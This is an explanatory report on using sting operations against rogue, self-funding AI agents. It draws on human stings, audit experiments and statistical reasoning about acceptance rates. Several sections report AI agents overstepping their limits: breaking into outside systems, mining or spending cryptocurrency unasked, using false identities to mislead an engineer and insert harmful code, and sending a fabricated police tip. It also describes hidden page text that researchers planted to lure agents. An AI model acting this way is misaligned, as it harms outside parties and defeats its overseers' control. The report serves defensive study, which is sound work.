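# Sting operations against rogue AI agents: defenders posing as mass-casualty clients

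## What a sting on a rogue AI seller would be

A sting is a police operation in which an officer, or a civilian working with the police, poses as a customer or an accomplice and gathers evidence once the suspect goes along. American police began running modern stings in the 1970s, at first with fake storefronts that dealt in stolen goods. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police departments, lists later stings against drug dealers, corrupt officials, car thieves and shops that sell alcohol to minors.

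One idea for defending against dangerous AI is to run sting operations on it. Police, or AI systems working for them, would pose as customers who want a mass-casualty attack. They would offer the job to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) that run outside anyone's control. This would expose the agents that accept. Other agents that learned of the stings might refuse such work, since any customer could be a police officer. As of early December 2026, no public report describes a sting of this kind on an AI system, so the nearest evidence comes from stings on people.

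### The arrest of Jesse Korff

In April 2013 agents of Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), began investigating Black Market Reloaded, a marketplace on the anonymous Tor network where vendors sold drugs, guns, explosives and toxins for Bitcoin. One vendor, Jesse Korff, 19, of LaBelle, Florida, advertised two poisons, ricin and abrin. ICE's announcement, *Fla. man arrested, charged in NJ with sale of deadly toxin* (2014), and the summary of the criminal complaint in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Dark web' vendor allegedly sold poison to covert agent in N.J* describe the operation stage by stage.

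An undercover agent in Newark made the approach by opening an account on the marketplace and writing to Korff with questions about abrin. Korff was answering them by 23 December 2013. The agent made the offer on 31 December, agreeing to pay $1,500 in Bitcoin for one dose, and Korff accepted. On 5 January he sent a payment address and said he would leave the package at a highway rest stop, which he named. Eight days later he proposed a second dose for another $1,000.

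As the sale progressed, investigators collected the messages and the payment record, watched the rest stop, traced a car they saw there to Korff, and then watched his house. On the arranged day he left the package, an agent collected it, and a laboratory found abrin inside. Federal agents arrested Korff on 18 January 2014. He pleaded guilty to eleven counts that August, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Man Admits Role In International Murder Conspiracy* (2014), and was sentenced to 110 months in prison in February 2015.

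The sting also interrupted a sale that the police had not arranged. Korff had already shipped toxins to India, Austria, Denmark and the United Kingdom. In December 2013 he supplied a woman in London who intended to kill someone she claimed was her mother, and when the first dose did not work, he agreed to send another. ICE's *Florida man sentenced to 110 months in prison* (2015) reports that the undercover agent reached him before he shipped the second dose, and that agents found it when they searched his property. Police in England, Denmark and Austria used evidence from the case against related crimes there.

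The first three stages (approach, offer and acceptance) would carry over to an AI seller mostly unchanged, because they took place in typed messages between strangers. The last two would not. Korff was only a screen name on the marketplace until he drove out to inspect a rest stop, which linked him to a car and a home address. An AI system that delivers its work as text or files never has to make such a trip. A court also cannot jail it, so defenders would have to impose some other loss, such as cutting off its computing or seizing its money. The scale would differ too, because the one customer whose purpose prosecutors described wanted to kill a single person, and a vendor willing to help with that may still refuse to help with a massacre.

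### The parties

In this report, a rogue AI agent is an AI system that runs, acts and pays for its own computing outside the control of any developer or lawful operator. A seller is a rogue AI agent that offers services for money, while Korff and others like him are called human sellers. A willing seller is one that agrees to the job when someone offers it, and the term implies nothing about its inner life.

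This sense of "rogue" is stricter than the one used in the news. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group of AI-safety researchers, uses the word for agents that act outside their intended scope or complete a task in an unintended way, according to The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. An agent can be rogue in Swarmchasers' sense while its developer still pays the bill and can switch it off.

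A genuine client is a person or group that wants a mass-casualty attack and seeks help with it. A fake buyer is a defender who poses as a client to test, identify or deter sellers, as the undercover agent did with Korff. A fake seller is a defender who poses as a supplier to catch clients. An undercover FBI operation caught Jason Siesser of Missouri trying to buy a poisonous chemical on the dark web in 2018, according to The Record's *Man sentenced to prison after attempting to buy a neurotoxin*. He was sentenced to 12 years for seeking what the US Department of Justice, in *Man Sentenced to 12 Years for Attempting to Purchase Chemical Weapon*, described as a weapon capable of killing hundreds.

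### Honeypots, test purchases and laboratory tests

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, most stings have four elements: an opportunity to commit a crime, which the police create or exploit; a likely offender whom they target; some deception; and a moment when they reveal themselves and make arrests. Korff's case has all four. Several related techniques lack one or more, and it is easy to mistake evidence about them for evidence about stings.

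A honeypot is a passive trap that looks vulnerable and records whoever turns up. In 2026, the security company Symantec ran one that imitated an unprotected AI service on the open internet, and it drew more than 127,000 requests. That summer it captured the full instruction set of an attack agent that hunted for other people's AI models to run on, with about 74 tools and permission for up to 100,000 actions without human approval, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. So defenders can already catch AI agents with bait, but human criminals operated this agent. Symantec also approached nobody and proposed no crime, whereas a sting begins with a seller whom the defender has picked out.

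A test purchase, such as when police send a teenager into a shop to buy beer, measures compliance, while a sting in the full sense goes on to build a case against one particular seller. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing classes test purchases as stings, which is reasonable when an arrest follows. An inspector who visits a hundred shops learns what share of them sell to minors, and that share is useful even if nobody goes to court. The corresponding figure for AI sellers would be the acceptance rate, the share of approaches that sellers of a given kind accept.

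In a laboratory evaluation, a developer or testing body puts a model it controls into a staged situation and records the response. The tester can repeat the scene hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, which no undercover officer can do. The target of a sting runs on somebody else's machines, possibly with altered weights or new instructions, so a laboratory result for the original model may not hold for it.

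One episode from October 2026 falls between these categories. Swarmchasers had spent days tracking a group of agents on Tencent's cloud servers that made more than 2,600 attempts to extract visitor information from Amap, a Chinese map service. After seeing signs that some agents had found their published findings, the researchers added text to the web page, invisible to human readers, that described an invented messaging service for agents that needed help. Messages began to arrive on 7 October, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*. One agent said it was checking map data, then declined on security grounds to give details of its system. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that others named Anthropic's Claude as their model, which the researchers thought unlikely after analysing the writing.

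TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* describes the exchange as apparently the first time anyone had talked to such agents while they were running. It is the best available evidence that a defender can deceive live AI agents into contact. It doesn't show whether agents would accept a criminal proposal, because the researchers only offered help with a harmless task. Tencent also confirmed that the agents were part of an evaluation it was running, so none of them needed to earn money.

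### Detection and deterrence

A sting can detect sellers that would take the job, so that someone can act against them. It can also deter sellers, including those that no fake buyer ever contacts. The Korff case succeeded at detection. The agent in charge at Newark hoped it would also deter, calling the sentence a warning to others who use such markets, but ICE gave no evidence that anyone heeded the warning. Such evidence would be hard to get, because it would consist of sales that did not happen.

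Studies of the wider effect of stings have found modest results. *Negative Features of Sting Operations*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reviews the research and finds that stings commonly reduce the crime they target, but for three months to a year at best. Most studies that found a longer-lasting benefit covered other police measures at the same time, so the benefit can't be credited to the sting alone. The strongest result in the review comes from Chicago, where stings on illegal handgun sales coincided with a 46 percent reduction in the availability of the guns that lasted throughout the 12-month study. Police there had publicised the operation heavily in advance and backed it with lawsuits and licence suspensions against dealers. The same study found no effect in Gary, Indiana, where there was less publicity and no targeted enforcement.

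All of this concerns human offenders and mostly everyday crime, but the contrast between the two cities suggests that detection and deterrence can conflict. A sting can detect sellers in secret, but it deters others only if they hear about it. Publicity also puts the remaining sellers on guard, which makes them harder to detect next time. A defender who wants both has to decide how much to reveal and when.

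### What AI agents had done by December 2026

In 2026 several developers and one government institute disclosed that AI agents had acted without authorisation against real targets. OpenAI revealed at a security conference in August that its agents had exploited the company's own test infrastructure for weeks before breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left messages for one another on an improvised board, and when staff accidentally wiped it, the agents had a replacement within two days, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations between April and July through a misconfigured test environment, and that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up homicide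 tip in July.

The case most relevant to a seller comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. In August it reported that two agents under evaluation, one built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious incident, according to The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*, the agent built on Mythos 5 created false identities online, set out to mislead a software engineer and tried to get harmful code into an open-source project. An AI system trading in secret would need the same skills.

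These agents still fall short of the definition. They ran on machines that their developers or testers provided and paid for, and Axios observed that across dozens of such breaches humans had set the objective and the agents had improvised ways to reach it. The two agents in cases involving money have the same limit, and neither had a customer. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME, an experimental agent from a laboratory linked to Alibaba, diverted processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency unasked. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes how, in June, an OpenAI research model searched for cryptocurrency wallets that it could open with publicly known recovery phrases, then spent the worthless test tokens in one of them to finish a task.

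Some AI agents already sell services. On a platform called iLands, people set up agents that must earn credits to pay for their own computing. In September, these agents flooded the inboxes of journalists and academics with offers such as a fact-check for $20. The founder, Kaixin Tang, told one recipient that the company had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*).

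Business was poor. According to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, one agent, Wren, asked a local newspaper to pay $75 for a 700-word article and noted in its log on 29 September that it had earned nothing and had funds for five more days. Tang said in a statement, reproduced by the journalist Smith (2026), that there were more than 27,000 agents and that 173 of them had run out of credit and gone dormant. The low number of dormant agents is weak evidence that the others were earning money, because the starting balance alone lasts two to six weeks at the average rate of spending Tang gave, and the company was still covering much of the cost.

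Paying in advance is also risky for fake buyers, because the money funds the target until the defenders act. By Tang's figures, the average agent used about 23 cents' worth of computing a day, so the $1,500 deposit that the undercover agent sent to Korff would keep one running for about eighteen years. A system doing serious work would use up the money far sooner.

The sellers of AI on criminal markets are people. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes one who offers MONST3R-AI, a hacking agent that runs on stolen access keys to commercial models, so the keys' owners pay for its use. Some of the trade is fraud. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, from December, covers a Russian study whose analysts examined the leaked code of one "unrestricted" hacking AI and found an ordinary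 open model that paraphrased public articles. The same analysts reviewed 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks and counted five in which the model acted autonomously or nearly so, a count that includes lawful security research and tests that got out of control.

As of early December 2026, no public report described a self-supporting AI system selling services of any kind, violent or otherwise. The attack that came closest to a business run without people was JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security firm Sysdig disclosed in July. An AI agent handled everything from reconnaissance to encryption with no human directing the technical work, but victims had no reliable way to pay, according to *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. TRM Labs also found that buyers on darknet markets warn each other off anything that looks AI-made,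 which would make it harder for an AI vendor to attract customers.

### The assumption about profit

A sting on AI sellers makes sense only if some of them would consider a contract for mass killing because it pays. Scenarios in which populations of rogue AI systems compete for income depend on this assumption, which no event of 2026 has tested.

The iLands emails slightly support this, because agents short of funds looked for paying strangers, apparently without being told to. They offered map trivia and essays about being an agent. Selling those is very different from helping with mass murder, which most AI systems may never do at any price.

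The possibility of theft also weakens the assumption. Symantec's researchers noted that running a model always costs someone money, and that the criminals they caught had simply moved the cost onto their victims. A rogue AI agent that could do the same for itself would have little need for clients, and without clients it would never meet a fake buyer. It would have reason to take the contract only if the fee, after allowing for the chance that the client was the police, exceeded what it could steal or earn from more routine work. Human sellers do not always weigh this well, as when Korff accepted $2,500 for a sale that led to charges carrying a possible life sentence.

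## How willing the most reckless seller is

A client who wants help with a mass-casualty attack needs only one seller to agree, so the danger depends on the most willing seller the client can reach. If ninety-nine refuse and the hundredth accepts, the client has lost time and perhaps risked exposure, but still has a supplier. A defender therefore learns little about the danger from knowing that the typical rogue AI agent would refuse.

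The arithmetic is short. Let a be the acceptance rate, and suppose for now that each seller decides independently of the others. One seller refuses with probability 1 − a, and n sellers all refuse with probability (1 − a)^n. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore:

1 − (1 − a)^n

At an acceptance rate of 1%, the client has a 50% chance of at least one yes from 69 sellers, 63% from 100, and 95% from 300. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the chance with 100 sellers drops to about 10%, but with 3,000 it is 95% again. When the rate is low, the chance depends almost entirely on the rate multiplied by the number of sellers, so ten times as many sellers cancel out a tenfold drop in the rate. This is worrying when the sellers are software, because copying software is much easier than making it behave better.

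An acceptance rate of 1% could mean that every seller accepts one request in a hundred, depending on wording and chance, or that one seller in a hundred always accepts and the rest never do. A client who approaches each seller once has about the same prospects in both cases. But asking again after a refusal can work only in the first case.

### Copies of one system

The formula assumes independent sellers, but copies of an AI system are not independent. All running copies that share the same weights and goals form a lineage. If a lineage has a single fixed disposition towards such work, asking a second copy is much like asking the first one again.

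Suppose 1,000 sellers belong to five lineages of 200 copies each, and each lineage has a 1% chance of being willing. Treating the five lineages as independent gives a 4.9% chance that at least one seller is willing, whereas treating all 1,000 copies as independent makes it almost certain.

This isn't as reassuring as it looks, because the expected number of willing sellers is ten either way. With independent sellers there would nearly always be a few. With five lineages there would usually be none, but about one time in twenty there would be 200 or more, and the client would find one within a handful of approaches. (Copying also complicates any penalty, since the loss of one copy leaves the others running.)

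Real copies probably fall between full independence and perfect agreement. People from one household also tend to give similar answers, so survey statisticians calculate an "effective sample size", the number of independent answers that would carry as much information. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied this correction to five different language models that judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The number of yes votes per package varied about three times as much as it would have with independent judges, so the five models provided about as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations.

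If the answers of k copies correlate at ρ, the effective number of independent sellers is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). This can't exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand copies count as about two. The effective number is only a rough guide to the chance that at least one copy accepts. In the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of clustered answers, that chance is about 7% for a thousand copies with the same correlation and an average acceptance rate of 1%. With two independent sellers it would be 2%, and with a thousand independent sellers at least one acceptance would be virtually certain.

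Nobody has measured how strongly willingness correlates between copies of a rogue agent. The nearest evidence concerns mistakes on factual questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates. In three of its four sets of questions, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between two answers from different models. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's usual answer to each question, which fits a shared disposition plus some noise.

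Random variation in a system's answers could matter to a client. If a lineage refuses 99 times in 100 and accepts once by chance, a client could try for that acceptance by asking many copies or by asking one copy repeatedly. A chance acceptance may not help the client much, though, because help with an attack would take many steps and the same system could refuse at any of them.

Models from different lineages may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar errors,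 and so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

Making a wrong forecast is very different from agreeing to help with a massacre. But developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse similar things, so the models' refusals are probably at least as alike as their errors. The number of distinct lineages is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the number of independent sellers than as a count.

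### A scenario with 100,000 agents

No census of rogue AI agents exists, and the most specific numbers come from careful fiction. "Rogue Replication Timeline" (Ånestrand, 2025) branches off from the better-known *AI 2027* scenario. In it, someone openly releases a capable model in mid-2026. Some people deploy it carelessly and others deliberately send it out to copy itself, and by November about 100,000 rogue instances are running. Of these, 70% try to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% pursue miscellaneous goals and 3% want to cause destruction. Somebody, possibly an AI, sets up a dark-web marketplace called the Black Box where customers can hire rogue agents.

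These percentages are one author's guesses about a scenario that has not happened. The scenario helps show which features of a population of rogue agents would matter if one appeared.

The 70,000 earners are the natural targets for a sting, since they might take a contract for the fee. If one in 10,000 of them would accept a mass-casualty job, there would be about seven willing sellers, and the chance of at least one would be 99.9% if they decided independently. But in Ånestrand's scenario, the first wave descends from a single released model, and in early 2027 a stolen and leaked system replaces most of the existing population. A very large number of instances could therefore come from very few lineages, and their decisions might not be independent. However, some agents in the scenario retrain themselves to get around their built-in ethical limits and accidentally pick up harmful tendencies.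 Each such change starts a new lineage and would probably make acceptance more likely.

The 3,000 destructive agents do not need a fee. They contact terrorist groups unprompted, although at that stage they are not skilled enough to give meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction. The n in the formula should therefore include only sellers that could do the job. In Ånestrand's account, this group stays small because governments pursue it first, but it never disappears because agents from the other groups keep drifting into it.

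### Measuring willingness with fake customers

A defender can measure an acceptance rate by approaching sellers and counting how many accept. The largest exercise of this kind involved human sellers and a much milder request. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, posed as customers who wanted to buy shell companies, which have no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. International standards require a firm that sells one to identify its true owner, because an untraceable company makes it easy to hide criminal money.

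In the project, known as Global Shell Games, researchers posed as 21 invented consultants. They sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries, according to *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman. Each email asked, among other things, what identity documents the firm would need. The researchers assigned customer profiles to firms at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect the profile and not the firm.

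The neutral customer came from a small, wealthy country with little corruption. The customer with terrorism warning signs was a citizen of one of four countries that people associate with terrorism, and said he worked in Saudi Arabia for an Islamic charity. Another came from a country with high corruption and worked in government procurement, and another offered to pay extra for confidentiality. These were the results outside the main US sample, which the researchers ran separately:

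| Customer profile | Approaches | Offers with no identity check | Share of approaches | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,118 | 97 | 8.68% | 44.90% |
| Corruption signs | 429 | 38 | 8.86% | 53.61% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 23 | 6.04% | 49.87% |
| Terrorism signs | 425 | 23 | 5.41% | 58.12% |

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman convert these shares into the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one offer without an identity check. The average was 11.5 for the neutral customer and 18.5 for the customer who showed signs of terrorism. The gap was larger in the US sample, where the averages were 9 and 17.4.

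The firms as a group did react to the terrorism signs, cutting such offers by more than a third. This would have been a small nuisance for the customer. If firms decide independently, the neutral customer has to write to 33 of them for a 95% chance of at least one offer, and the customer showing terrorism signs has to write to 54.

Firms showed much of that caution by not replying. They replied to 55% of the neutral emails and 42% of those with signs of terrorism. Of the firms that replied, 16% asked for no documents after a neutral email and 13% after one with signs of terrorism, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

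The email promising extra payment drew no more offers without an identity check than the neutral email did. In a later experiment on banks, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) again made thousands of approaches and found that banks hardly distinguished between risky and safe customers, or between larger and smaller sums. They suggest that the banks may have been following routines instead of weighing risk against reward. If AI sellers behaved the same way, offering a higher fee would do little to find the reckless ones, and greater risk might not deter them much.

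The pattern also seems to last. The researchers repeated the shell-company experiment in 2020 and 2021, after governments had tightened the rules, with about 5,400 approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports offers without an identity check in 10% of cases, compared with 8.7% across the whole first round. The comparison is tentative because the two rounds drew on different pools of firms and the paper is preliminary.

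### Why 5.41% is not a rate for terrorism

The result does not show that one firm in eighteen would knowingly help a terrorist, because the warning signs were only hints. Nearly everyone who fits the customer's profile is innocent, and a firm that treated the customer like any other may have been careless about documents without suspecting anything. The product was also ordinary and had lawful uses. A request that openly mentioned an attack would presumably have drawn far fewer offers, perhaps none, but the experiment gives no way to estimate how many.

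The researchers also measured offers made by email, not companies delivered. They could approach only firms they could find. *Funding Terror* (Baradaran, Findley and colleagues, 2014) explains that no definitive list of such firms exists, so the team built its own by searching the internet for phrases such as "company formation". That search would have missed a firm that worked only through personal introductions.

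The method does carry over to AI sellers. An acceptance rate for mass-casualty offers would be hard to interpret without a comparison, since an agent might ignore a request because the request is horrifying or because the agent ignores all strangers. Findley and colleagues dealt with this by writing again to the firms that had not replied, asking only whether they were still in business. Most did not answer that either, so their earlier silence had not been a refusal. Defenders would need a similar baseline for AI agents, using requests with no hint of violence.

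### Attempts to buy guns

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested a more openly illegal request. In *Internet Firearm Sales* (2017), GAO reports that its agents tried to buy guns from private sellers on ordinary websites while revealing that the sale would be illegal. In some cases, the buyer said he was a convicted felon or had a dishonourable discharge from the military.

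The agents made 72 attempts to buy guns and received none. Sellers refused in 56 of them, and the website froze the agents' account in 5. The remaining 11 sellers appeared to be scammers, and two of them took the money and sent nothing. A seller who accepts an order may therefore not intend to deliver.

On a dark-web marketplace the agents tried seven times to buy a gun and received two, an AR-15 rifle with its serial number removed and an Uzi that the seller advertised as fully automatic. In the other five cases the seller stopped replying, said the gun was no longer available, refused to use an escrow account, or had technical problems with the site.

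The 0 out of 72 and 2 out of 7 results came from different requests, so they don't show that dark-web sellers are far more reckless. On the dark web, the agents never mentioned that they might be barred from owning a gun, so those sellers did not have to decide whether to supply someone who had admitted it. The agents also stopped testing after a successful purchase, which tends to inflate a success rate. Even without that problem, two successes in seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. GAO warns against generalising from the results, which it describes as illustrative.

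The tests illustrate how an average can mislead. A survey of all private gun sellers on the internet would mostly cover people on ordinary websites and would find a low acceptance rate. But a buyer who wants an illegal gun will go straight to where people trade illegal guns. Likewise, the relevant acceptance rate for AI sellers is the one in the part of the market where a genuine client would search.

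### What a run of refusals proves

Suppose defenders approach 300 AI sellers with a mass-casualty offer and every one refuses. If the true acceptance rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The defenders can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n refusals with no acceptances is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 refusals, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

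These limits are weak because a client needs only one seller to agree. An acceptance rate just under 1% could still leave about ten willing sellers among a thousand. Ruling out even one willing seller is harder. If exactly one of a thousand sellers is willing and defenders test 300 at random, they have a 70% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, they would have to test 950, nearly the whole market.

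The evidence is weaker still if many of the agents are copies of one another. If the 300 refusals came from three lineages, each with a single disposition, the defenders have made only three observations. The 95% upper limit on the share of willing lineages is then 63%, so they have learned almost nothing about that share. They would learn more by approaching one agent from each of 30 lineages, which would lower the limit to about 10% if all of them refused. Defenders therefore need to tell lineages apart to measure willingness, even before they try to trace a seller.

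The answers also have to be real refusals. If 45% of the sellers never replied, as happened with the neutral emails in Global Shell Games, 300 approaches would yield only 165 refusals, and the upper limit on the acceptance rate would rise to 1.8%. Similarly, only 27 of GAO's 56 surface-web refusals came after the buyer disclosed why the law barred him. The other 29 came from sellers who said they would not ship a gun. Those 27 refusals are compatible with an acceptance rate of up to about 10%.

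A seller may also refuse because it suspects a sting, which none of these counts record. Such a seller might agree to help a client it trusted. The stings would have deterred it in that instance, but its refusal wouldn't show how willing it would be once the suspicion had gone. Testers could separate suspicion from unwillingness in a laboratory by varying how plausible the customer looks.

Finally, the 1% limit applies only to the kind of seller the defenders reached, during the period when they were asking. It doesn't cover an agent whose operator later changes its instructions, or whose weights someone alters. Agents that advertise openly and answer strangers are the easiest to test. They may be more reckless than other sellers, which would make the measured rate too high, or they may be the harmless ones, which would make it too low. Defenders can learn very little from three hundred of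 their refusals about a seller that works only for clients somebody has vouched for.

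## What an acceptance proves and whom it identifies

When a seller accepts a mass-casualty offer, the defender has only a message agreeing to it. To conclude that a dangerous AI system sent the message, the defender has to assume that the seller is an AI system, will try to deliver, believed the offer was real, and is capable of the work. Any of these assumptions can be false. Even if all four are true, the defender doesn't yet know where the system is running or who pays for it.

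### False acceptances

Fraud is probably the most common reason for a false acceptance. Every seller who agreed to GAO's illegal gun requests on ordinary websites appeared to be a scammer. A scammer can agree to anything because he never has to deliver it, and a client who has paid for a mass-casualty attack can't report the fraud without incriminating himself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market contains 10 sellers who are willing and able to help with an attack and 100 fraudsters who will promise anything for a deposit. If all of them accept, only 9% of the acceptances come from dangerous sellers. Now suppose the defender adds a test that 80% of the dangerous sellers and 5% of the fraudsters pass. That leaves 8 dangerous sellers and 5 fraudsters, so 62% of those who pass are dangerous. A second test of the same strength would raise the figure to 96%, but only if the fraudsters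 who passed the first test are no better than the others at passing the second. They may well be better, since a fraudster with access to a good commercial model could pass both.

A defender can also test a seller by paying it for a harmless job of similar difficulty. This separates sellers that deliver from those that take the money and vanish, and it exposes agents that are willing but incompetent. It doesn't show that the seller would deliver on the violent job. If defenders can work out which model the seller runs on, they can test that model's abilities in a laboratory without dealing with the seller. An incompetent but willing agent would still be worth watching, because it could later move to a better model.

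A human seller may pose as an AI, or an AI as a human. The text of the messages can't show which it is, since a person can have software write them and a model can imitate a person. An agent's claims about itself are also poor evidence. Some of the agents on Tencent's servers said their model was Claude, but the researchers they told doubted it. Records of where the messages came from would be more useful. A human who agrees to help with a massacre is also dangerous, but the police would then need to find a person to arrest rather than a server to switch off.

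The seller may also be another defender. Police already run fake sellers, and the man who tried to buy a chemical weapon was dealing with the FBI. A fake seller will readily accept a fake buyer's request. Police forces avoid this by telling one another about their operations, which they call deconfliction. If AI systems ran thousands of fake buyers and sellers, the defenders would need a shared register to check each acceptance against, and a leak of that register would expose every operation on it.

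An agent that suspects a test and plays along is the hardest case to interpret. It might say yes to find out who is asking, or because it thinks the exchange is an exercise with no consequences. Defenders could compare its behaviour in laboratory versions of the exchange that differ only in realism. But an agent that believes it is in a test can still do damage, because a misconfigured test can reach real systems, as Anthropic's did. An agent that would help with any attack it judged fictional is dangerous if its judgement is poor.

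Chance acceptances are easier to deal with. If a system refuses 99 times in 100 and its answers are independent, it will accept three offers in a row only once in a million times, so a repeated yes points to a stable disposition. (A yes that the fake buyer obtained by wearing down a reluctant agent proves much less.)

The best evidence would come from the machine running the agent. If defenders seized it intact, they could read the agent's logs, see whether it had started on the job, and test the captured copy in isolation with as many staged offers as they liked. This would distinguish most of the cases above without harming anyone, but defenders would get this evidence only after the seizure it is supposed to justify. A sensible defender would therefore match the action to the strength of the evidence. An acceptance alone might justify asking a hosting company to preserve its records, but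 erasing an agent or taking its money would require stronger evidence.

### What a fake client adds to transaction records

A sting can still produce a record of what the seller knew when it agreed, which surveillance usually can't. One of the clearest examples is Operation Token Mirrors, an FBI investigation of firms that manipulated cryptocurrency prices. The firms were market makers, whose normal business is to buy and sell an asset continuously so that other people can trade it easily. Some of them also sold wash trading, in which a firm trades with itself to make a cryptocurrency look popular.

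The FBI created a company and a cryptocurrency, both called NexFundAI, and people posing as its promoters talked to market makers about their services. In October 2024 prosecutors unsealed charges against eighteen people and companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*. Three of the firms, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, faced charges over work for NexFundAI itself. The authorities seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and deactivated trading bots responsible for millions of dollars' worth of wash trades in about 60 cryptocurrencies.

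Trading records alone would have made a weaker case. They show one wallet selling to another, which could also be a sale between strangers, and ZM Quant allegedly spread its trades over several wallets so that they would not look fake. The conversations provided the missing evidence. A CLS Global employee allegedly told a prospective client that the firm's algorithm made "self-trades", and added, "I know that it's wash trading". MyTrade's founder, who agreed to plead guilty, also gave the FBI information about two competitors when he told the supposed promoters of NexFundAI that his service was better than those of CLS and Gotbit, a fourth firm in the case.

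Noda (2026), a software engineer writing on a company blog, reports that the operation led to indictments of ten foreign nationals at four firms in March 2026. When the US Department of Justice announced the charges, four other defendants had already pleaded guilty, and the remaining charges were still allegations.

A 2026 case against a money-laundering service called AudiA6 shows the same contrast in numbers. For a fee, AudiA6 exchanged customers' cryptocurrency for other cryptocurrency that was supposed to have no link to it. The IRS's *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026) reports that customers had deposited about 10,333 bitcoin, worth some $389 million at the time. Investigators could trace only 393 bitcoin, or about 4%, directly to known criminal sources. More came from such sources indirectly, but the records could not show what the operators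 knew about any of it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly feds charge two with running a cryptocurrency money laundering scheme* (2026) describes six undercover transactions between December 2022 and May 2026 in which agents said that the money was dirty and AudiA6 processed it anyway. Without the agents' statements, the same transfers would have proved very little. When an agent asked in April 2026 whether stolen bitcoin was acceptable, the operator allegedly replied, "don't care", and then laundered about $5,000 for a fee of about $300. A few weeks later he allegedly handled what the agent described as the proceeds of cocaine sales. Prosecutors charged the two alleged operators with, among other things, "sting money laundering", which covers money that an undercover agent has presented as criminal.

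For an AI seller, the equivalent would be a conversation in which the agent was told what the job was for and continued. This would show that being told the purpose did not stop the agent, which a log of files sent and payments received could not show. It doesn't require any view about what the agent experiences.

Both of these stings went further than a mass-casualty sting could. The market makers actually traded the FBI's cryptocurrency, and AudiA6 laundered the agents' bitcoin, so investigators saw the crime completed with little harm. Defenders can't let a seller complete its part of a mass-casualty attack to find out whether it was serious. Korff's sale was an intermediate case, because the agents could seize the one dose of poison as soon as he delivered it. If an AI seller's product is information, the defender can receive it safely, but the seller still has it and could sell it to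 someone else. Defenders would therefore probably have to stop the transaction earlier, with more doubt about what the acceptance meant.

### From an address to a machine

A seller that says yes reveals a messaging account and, once it asks for payment, a payment address. Neither identifies the machine the agent runs on, so investigators would have to go through companies that keep records to find it.

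Payments are one way to identify who is behind an agent. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so anyone can follow money from wallet to wallet. The ledger contains no names, but the money often ends up with a business that knows its customer, such as an exchange that converts cryptocurrency into dollars or a company that rents out servers. AudiA6 promised its customers that nobody could trace their funds, but investigators could trace the transactions directly through exchange records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

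The name on an account may not identify who controls it. The crypto laundering operation AudiA6 moved money through thousands of exchange accounts it had opened with stolen or purchased identities. Investigators found more than 6,000 identity records linked to such accounts, according to FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline*, which reproduces an announcement by Europol, the EU's police agency. A rogue AI agent has no passport of its own, so it would have even more reason to use someone else's. Defenders who acted on the name alone could freeze an identity theft victim's bank account.

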